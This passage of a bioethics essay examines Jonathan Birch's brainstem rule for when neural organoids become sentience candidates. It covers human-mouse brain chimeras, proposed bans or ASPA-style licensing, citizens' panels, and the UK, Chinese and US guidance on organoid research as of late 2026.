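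Birch also argues in the other direction, starting from a person who has lost their whole body except for a brain with a fully functional brainstem. He thinks nobody would have a right to be confident that this person was no longer sentient. An organoid with a functioning brainstem would be a similar system, reached "by building up rather than by stripping away". A similar doubt applies here, because the organoid's brainstem lacks the person's years of dealing with hunger, cold and injury. On Merker's theory, the midbrain supports experience as part of a system that models the animal and its surroundings and directs behaviour to meet its needs. Solms also ties feeling to bodily needs. An organoid in a dish has almost no needs for its midbrain to register, so even on the theories behind the rule, it may not be sentient unless it has a body or a substitute for one.

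This objection need not defeat the rule, since it would be rash to assume that a history in a body is essential, but it does make the word "functioning" more important. Laboratories have made midbrain organoids for years, mostly to study Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine-producing neurons in the midbrain die. The neurons in these organoids fire and release dopamine, so they function in one sense, but Birch requires tissue that regulates arousal.

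Sleep-wake cycles alone are not enough either, because even jellyfish, which have no brain, enter a sleep-like state. A convincing experiment would show the midbrain tissue switching the rest of an organoid between sustained states of higher and lower activity. It would also show that the switching stops when researchers silence the midbrain tissue. Birch doesn't specify how many neurons or which circuits are needed, so people would have to decide what to do about, say, an organoid that regulates arousal but has no periaqueductal grey.

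### From cortical tissue to a borrowed brainstem

A cortical organoid on its own does not satisfy the rule, however large or old it is. Annie Kathuria's multi-region organoid, which her team at Johns Hopkins University described in 2025, is more interesting. The team used sticky proteins to join cortical tissue, midbrain and hindbrain tissue, and simple blood vessels. The organoid contained six or seven million neurons and about 80 per cent of the cell types found in a fetal brain at around 40 days. Its parts began to produce electrical activity as a network.

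Kathuria's organoid contains the midbrain tissue that Birch says cortical organoids lack, but midbrain cells don't necessarily form a midbrain that controls arousal. No one has shown that these do, or that the organoid has sleep-wake cycles, which a 40-day fetus is far too young to have. On present evidence, the organoid doesn't satisfy the rule. It would still fit Birch's category of an investigation priority, because further recordings could plausibly change its status and the laboratories that grow such organoids control everything that happens to them.

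In *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, the Stanford law professor Henry Greely says that he isn't worried yet, but that an assembloid of 20 carefully chosen organoids might be about the size of a mouse brain, and that people are fairly sure mice feel pain. Size would matter much less to Birch than which organoids were chosen. Two organoids might satisfy the rule if one worked as a brainstem for the other, but 20 pieces of cortex would not.

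Birch imagines a case that avoids the problem of immature tissue, a variation on Giandomenico's experiment in which scientists connect an organoid to the whole living brainstem of a mouse. He would treat this system as a sentience candidate for consistency, because it might have the same midbrain mechanisms that lead him to count people with hydranencephaly as candidates.

That seems right, but on a midbrain-centric theory, a living mouse brainstem that still regulated arousal would be just as good a candidate without the human organoid attached. Physiologists have long kept the lower brainstem and spinal cord of newborn rats alive in a dish to study breathing. These preparations usually leave out the midbrain, so they don't raise the same concern. A preparation with a working midbrain would raise it, and Birch's reasoning would apply even though his rule mentions only organoids.

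### Human tissue in living animals

Birch doesn't need the brainstem rule for a chimera, because the host is already sentient. People need to find out how the graft changes the animal's abilities and welfare.

Early transplants seemed to change little. Rusty Gage's team at the Salk Institute transplanted human organoids into adult mice in 2018, and the mice "didn't seem any smarter than usual", as Tayag reports in *Human Mini-Brains Implanted Into Mice Didn't Just Survive, They Integrated*. In 2022 Pașca's group used newborn rats, whose brains were still forming connections. According to The Swaddle's *human neurons were transplanted into rats to study brain disorders*, the researchers trained the rats to expect water when a light came on, and the rats licked the spout when light shone on the graft.

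The rats could evidently use signals from the human neurons. That doesn't mean the neurons themselves felt anything, despite the headline of a 2022 New York Times article, *Human Brain Cells Grow in Rats, and Feel What the Rats Feel*. Before the work began, experts at Stanford urged Pașca to pay special attention to the animals' pain and well-being. "You don't know what you might see," Greely, also of Stanford, told the newspaper.

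Pașca's group went much further in September 2026, when Konstantin Kaganovsky and colleagues described "xenocortical" mice in *Nature*. Human neurons develop at least 20 times more slowly than mouse neurons, so in an ordinary mouse brain the host's cells make most of the connections first. To remove this competition, the team deleted a gene that controls the formation of the cortex and hippocampus, as Cottier explains in *Human brain organoid transplants mesh with mouse brains, forming active neural circuits*. The mice were born with about half the normal brain volume, and the researchers put four organoids, each with about 100,000 neurons, into the empty space. Within a few months there were about four million human neurons, and their fibres extended as far as the spinal cord.

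The mice had lost about 14 million neurons of their own, according to NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026), and the human cells did not form proper layers, so this was not a transplant of a human cortex. But the graft did mature in ways that organoids in a dish do not. It acquired a blood supply and produced von Economo neurons, which scientists associate with social cognition and had never seen in a dish-grown organoid.

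The "apallial" mice, which lacked most of their cortex and received no graft, moved surprisingly well but did poorly on memory tasks. Pașca told NPR that the mice with grafts did better on these tasks and in their interactions with other mice, and that the human cells were "perhaps" restoring some lost functions. The bioethicist Lavazza (2026) writes in *When sentience becomes a moving target* that the grafted mice's spontaneous behaviour fell between that of ordinary mice and apallial ones.

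Scientists disagree about how well the graft works as part of the brain. Stanford Report's *Researchers create advanced model for studying brain development, disorders* (2026) describes "working connections" with the mouse's brain. Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, thinks the study documents the anatomical connections well but does not show functional integration. The graft is immature, and its activity resembles that of developing tissue. If he is right, the improvement in behaviour is hard to interpret, because a graft might help the surviving mouse tissue without processing information itself.

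Taken literally, the brainstem rule covers these mice, since the human tissue sends fibres into a living brain with its brainstem in place. Birch would count the mice as sentient anyway, but his reason is less secure here than it was for the rats of 2022. On midbrain-centric theories, an apallial mouse can still feel because it has kept the structures needed for feeling. On R2 and R3, a mammal needs its neocortex to feel, and an apallial mouse has lost most of it. A cortex-centric theorist might therefore doubt that the mouse feels much, and wonder whether the human graft restores some of that capacity. The mouse remains a sentience candidate on either view, but the graft could affect whether it is sentient as well as how it fares.

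Lavazza also argues against treating sentience as a fixed property of the host species, because an animal's sentience may change as the graft matures. The animal might suffer more, suffer as before but lose the usual ways of showing it, or have unfamiliar experiences that nobody knows how to interpret. In each case, people who relied on normal mouse behaviour could underestimate the harm.

The results so far don't settle which of these is happening, if any. Grafted, apallial and ordinary mice all withdrew from heat and touch in much the same way. But withdrawal can be a reflex, so this is poor evidence about how unpleasant the stimulus felt. Lavazza reports that Nita Farahany, a law professor and philosopher at Duke University, and Anil Seth noticed that the grafted mice spent less time in the centre of a darkened chamber than either of the other groups, and stood on their hind legs less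 often than ordinary mice. Researchers usually read such behaviour as a possible sign of anxiety. The missing cortex alone doesn't easily explain why the grafted mice spent less time in the centre, because the apallial mice lacked a cortex too, but the graft or the surgery might.

Welfare scientists normally learn what an animal needs by studying its wild relatives or an existing captive population. Birch and Browning pointed out in 2021 that new kinds of animal have neither. An ordinary laboratory mouse may be a poor guide to the needs of a mouse with human tissue in place of half its brain.

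The team stopped its experiments when the human cells were about six months old. Farahany, who served on the study's external ethics board, told NPR that the cells could not yet form a connection that researchers on human development consider a hallmark of consciousness. She agreed with the decision but wondered whether an animal on its way to consciousness might already have interests that matter. Stopping early limits what the human tissue can add to the mouse's experience. But the cutoff relies on the timetable of human development, as Koplin and Savulescu's threshold did. If the midbrain-centric theories are right, the mice could suffer long before that date.

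## How should the research be restricted or reviewed?

Birch argues that if an organoid were sentient, it could suffer even without a body to injure, much as amputees can feel pain in a missing limb. The comparison is imperfect because an amputee's brain received signals from the limb for years before losing it, but Birch only needs to show that harm is possible. Laboratories protect mice from pain largely by controlling what people do to them. Leaving an organoid alone might not protect it, because the harm could come from its own activity, so the surest precaution would be not to create it.

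### A ban or a licence

Birch offers two possible responses to an organoid that is a sentience candidate. Under Proposal 13 in his book, a government could ban the creation of that type of organoid for a limited time or indefinitely. He avoids the word "permanent" because no government can bind its successors. Under Proposal 14, scientists could work on such organoids only after an ethical review that weighed the likely harms against the benefits. The model is the UK's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, or ASPA. In 2021, Birch and Browning had already suggested extending the Act to organoids. A government could also ban some types and license others.

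Birch doesn't think a targeted ban would be drastic, because scientists could still study simpler neural organoids, as well as organoids of the kidney or gut. He compares such a ban to the UK's 14-day limit on growing human embryos for research. Scientists could learn a lot from older embryos, but he thinks society should be willing to give up that knowledge when the ethical concerns are serious. He thinks a ban on all organoid research would be excessive, because it would stop work that carries no realistic risk of suffering and because organoids show promise as a replacement for animals.

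The two options follow different precedents. Society allows harmful experiments on mice, which are certainly sentient, when the expected benefits are large enough. It is much less willing to risk creating sentient human embryos for research. A human organoid with a brainstem might be similar to a mouse in what it could feel, but it is made of human cells, like an embryo. Birch thinks animal law fits organoids better than embryo law does, because organoids are not embryos. Someone who thinks human origin matters in itself may prefer a ban, and better evidence about sentience would not settle that disagreement.

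### An application for an organoid with a brainstem

Under ASPA, the laboratory, the researcher and the project each need a licence. A local Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body examines the project before the Home Office decides. Suppose a similar system covered organoids, and a team wanted to study a severe inherited sleep disorder. The team would join cortical tissue grown from patients' cells to brainstem tissue that switched it between sleep-like and wake-like states. This organoid would satisfy the brainstem rule.

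The board would first ask whether the team needs a sentience candidate. If the team wants to test whether a drug poisons the affected neurons, midbrain tissue that regulates nothing might be enough, and the board should send the team back to that simpler model. The simpler tissue won't do if the team wants to learn why the patients cannot stay awake, because that requires studying the switching, which is also what makes the organoid a sentience candidate.

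The board would then ask how likely the work is to help patients and how well such immature tissue predicts what happens in an adult brain. It could require the team to use fewer organoids, leave out tissue that might process pain, or end the experiment as soon as the team had an answer. If the remaining risk still outweighed the benefits, the board should refuse. Under a targeted ban, the board would not consider the application.

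Staff can stop an animal experiment when a mouse looks ill or distressed, but an organoid would show no such signs, so the board would have to set most of its limits in advance. Scientists might also grow an organoid and only then discover that it regulates arousal. A workable scheme would need a rule covering projects with a realistic chance of producing a candidate and another for what to do if scientists produce one by accident, but Birch doesn't spell out either.

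### Consistency with animal research

Birch wants the same boards to review animal and organoid research, with more money and a wider range of expertise. They could then see when refusing an organoid project would send scientists back to mice, replacing possible suffering with certain suffering. He thinks it would be unjustified to always prefer experiments on clearly sentient animals to experiments on organoids that might be sentient. In his article, he also suggests considering targeted bans on harmful animal research that organoids could replace.

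The demand for consistency also creates a difficulty for Birch's own proposal. He counts adult insects and crabs as sentience candidates, but ASPA protects only living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. If ASPA also covered organoids that were candidates, an organoid could have more legal protection than a bee. Birch could reply that the law should protect more animals. When the EU left crabs and their relatives out of its animal research rules after objections about bureaucracy, he thought it would have been better to make the procedures more efficient. That reply is consistent, but it makes the organoid proposal part of a much larger reform.

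### Who should decide?

Birch would have experts judge whether an organoid is a sentience candidate and ordinary citizens judge which precautions are proportionate. How much risk to accept for medical progress is a question of values, and he doesn't think scientists or ethicists have special authority to answer it. He proposes a panel of at least 150 people, chosen at random to reflect the population, who would deliberate in groups of 10 to 25. The panel could add members from affected groups, which for organoids might include people with brain conditions. The organisers would publish a shortlist of options beforehand, and outsiders could insist on adding other feasible ones.

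The panel would apply four tests to each option:

- **Permissibility in principle:** Is the option compatible with human rights law and with society's shared values? A ban could pass even if it delayed a medical breakthrough, because Birch denies that such a delay violates anyone's right to life.
- **Adequacy:** Does it reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if that is impossible, by as much as any permissible option can? Voluntary guidance might fail if companies ignored it.
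- **Reasonable necessity:** Does it avoid costs beyond those needed for adequacy? A ban on all organoid research would fail, because a targeted ban could deal with the same risk at a lower cost.
- **Consistency:** Does it fit with how society treats comparable risks, including any that the option itself creates? A ban that led to more experiments on mice would need a special justification.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such panels power because citizens who disagree with a panel have no good reason to defer to it. Birch finds this convincing for radical changes, such as a law requiring everyone to be vegan. He thinks precautions for sentience candidates are different, because people already agree that some proportionate protection is appropriate and the panel only has to work out which precautions are proportionate. If its recommendation conflicted with a central policy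 of an elected government, he would consider a referendum.

Birch suggests that a university, funder or ethics body could hold its own panel on organoids without waiting for the government. UK bodies that review animal research already include lay members, and some have told Birch they feel marginalised by the experts. The four tests would give these lay members questions they could answer as well as any scientist.

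### Objections to precaution

Żuradzki (2021), in *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status*, argues that many ethicists worry only that regulators might permit research that harms tissue with high moral status. Regulators might also make the opposite mistake and ban research on tissue that has no such status, and society would then lose the benefits without protecting anyone. Żuradzki asks supporters of precaution to explain why even a very slight chance of harming the tissue should justify a ban.

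Birch has good replies to Żuradzki. A very slight chance of sentience would not make an organoid a candidate, since Birch's definition requires a realistic possibility. Żuradzki also sets aside, for simplicity, the option of limiting research without banning it, as licensing does. He is concerned with moral status close to a human's, or at least above that of laboratory animals, whereas Proposal 14 would give organoids roughly the protection that a mouse already has. Birch and Browning respond to the complaint that regulation would hold back medical advances by saying that the same complaint about animal research usually fails to persuade people.

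The objection is more serious for Proposal 13, because a ban gives up all the benefits of research on that type of organoid. Żuradzki may even understate the drawbacks. He assumes that a ban harms no one, but scientists might use more animals instead. Anyone who supports a ban should therefore explain why licensing would not reduce the risk enough.

Licensing is difficult because review boards must weigh a risk when nobody agrees on its probability. Birch accepts that they cannot do this precisely and asks them to compare risks in broad, qualitative terms. That may not be enough, because the better choice can depend on how likely organoids are to be sentient, which nobody knows. Suppose a project could use either 10 mice or 100 organoids, and that a sentient organoid would suffer as much as a mouse. If each organoid had a one-in-two chance of being sentient, the expected suffering would be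 five times as great with organoids as with mice. If the chance were one in a hundred, it would be a tenth as great.

In other cases the probability of sentience matters less. If one organoid replaced one mouse, expected suffering would fall as long as the organoid was not certain to be sentient, unless it could suffer more than the mouse. The problem is worst when a project needs many organoids for each animal it spares, or spares no animals at all. Birch recommends that experts advising citizens' panels use an agreed scale of words for probability and state how confident they are. He thinks a scale common in the UK government sets the threshold for "realistic possibility" too high, at about 40 per cent.

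Many people would also find it strange to put human tissue under a law about animals. Birch thinks this is a problem of "framing and wording", and suggests renaming ASPA or passing a new law modelled on it. That would deal with the name, but a law modelled on ASPA would also need separate rules on consent, because human tissue comes from a donor and animal law doesn't cover a donor's wishes. Donors often give broad consent to future research, and stem cells can last for decades. Someone who agreed to research on brain disease might not have agreed to the creation of tissue that could suffer. The law professor Nita Farahany discussed the problems with broad consent at an expert meeting in November 2025, according to The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*.

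### The rules in late 2026

No UK law specifically regulates neural organoids. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' 2024 briefing, *Neural organoids in research*, describes the gaps in existing law. The Human Tissue Act 2004 covers the donated cells but excludes material created outside the body. The embryo regulator's authority ends once scientists have broken up an embryo to obtain stem cells. ASPA applies to procedures that may cause a protected animal at least as much harm as the insertion of a needle. It therefore covers a mouse that receives a human graft but not an organoid in a dish, even if the organoid could feel something. The Health Research Authority's *HRA welcomes publication on neural organoid research* (2026) adds that organoid research comes within the regulator's remit if it involves people or their tissue.

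In May 2026 a Nuffield working group published a fuller report, *Neural Organoids*. Birch gave evidence to the group and commented on a draft. The group concluded that new legislation would be "premature" because organoids lack the biological complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience. It recommended national guidance instead, with a list of features that should lead to closer ethical review, and used Birch's term "sentience candidate" to explain the idea.

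The group's suggested features go beyond the brainstem rule to include the complexity of the tissue, its connections to computers or other tissue, and the aims of the experiment, such as reproducing responses to pain. Pașca's sensory-pathway assembloid has no brainstem, but it could qualify for closer review because of the experiment's aims. The consequences would be milder than under Birch's proposals because the guidance would have no legal force, and a warning sign would lead to more scrutiny without a presumption that the work should stop.

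These measures can work only if someone knows which experiments are taking place, and nobody currently has an overview. One of the group's nine recommendations is therefore that universities and companies keep a record of every neural organoid project. Private companies may have no ethics committee, and customers who rent remote access to FinalSpark's organoids don't have to disclose what they will do with them.

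The group also wanted the Home Office to update its 2016 guidance on human material in animals, which relies on a 2011 report by the Academy of Medical Sciences. That report recommends specialist review of experiments that might make an animal's brain function in a more "human-like" way, but doesn't define the phrase. Experiments like those on the xenocortical mice might well qualify, though the report was written before human neural organoids existed.

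On 29 October 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced that it would lead an alliance of regulators, funders, tissue banks and research organisations to write the guidance. Its *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* lists consent, animal welfare and a shared understanding of sentience among the likely subjects. The British Neuroscience Association reported in *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026) that it had joined a preparatory meeting. Birch would ask these experts whether neural organoids are sentience candidates, but he would want the public to decide what precautions are proportionate. The working group found that nobody had yet studied UK attitudes to neural organoids, and asked funders to pay for such work.

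Elsewhere, the rules are also mostly advisory. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, a leading body in the field, says in its current guidelines that there is no evidence of consciousness or pain perception in organoids that would raise concern. It asks researchers to be aware of ethical issues that may arise as organoids mature or scientists combine them. The 2024 Nuffield briefing quotes almost the same advice from the 2021 edition, so the society's position has barely changed even though the experiments have advanced considerably.

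In April 2025, China's national ethics committee issued what appear to be the first guidelines specifically for organoids. They call for specialised ethics committees and for monitoring neural organoids for signs of consciousness by several methods, including recordings of electrical activity. But they set no numerical thresholds, and nobody yet knows how to interpret such recordings in an organoid.

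Federal rules in the United States largely do not regulate organoids made from reprogrammed adult cells, though animal care committees review transplants. A 2021 advisory report from the US National Academies concluded that existing oversight was sufficient, according to Heidt's *New Report Dissects Ethics of Emerging Human Brain Cell Models*. But by November 2025, neuroscientists and bioethicists were calling for changes because the guidelines had struggled to keep up, as Lius reports in *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*. In *Science*, Pașca, Arlotta and others called for a continuing international process to monitor and guide the field. Experts also discussed these concerns that month at a meeting in Asilomar, California, but neither the meeting nor the *Science* article made any review mandatory.

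| Framework | Legally binding? | What triggers review? | Is possible sentience a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Tissue Act 2004 | Yes | Removing, storing or using donated human tissue | No |
| ASPA | Yes | A potentially harmful procedure on a protected animal | Not for an organoid in a dish |
| Stem cell society's guidelines | No | No special trigger for present neural organoids | Not at present |
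| China's 2025 guidelines | Ethical guidance | Organoid research, with extra safeguards for neural tissue | Scientists monitor for consciousness, but there is no set threshold |
| Guidance proposed in the Nuffield report | No | Features of the tissue, its connections or the experiment's aims | Yes, for closer ethical review |
| Birch's Proposal 14 | Yes, if enacted | An organoid that is a sentience candidate | Yes, for a licence |

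Birch and Browning argued in 2021 that governments should prepare changes to the law early, because legislation takes longer than the science does to advance. The Nuffield group is wary of legislating early, because a law could soon be out of date. The two positions are closer in practice, since neither would require licences for research on today's organoids. Parliament could pass a law that sets criteria for future regulation, which would apply only when a technology met them. The Nuffield group suggests something similar for new biotechnologies in general.

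Governments also have a reason to encourage the research. In November 2025 the UK government published a strategy for replacing animals in science, and it hopes that organoids will help. The Nuffield group welcomes this aim but notes that transplanting organoids into animals could increase the demand for laboratory animals.
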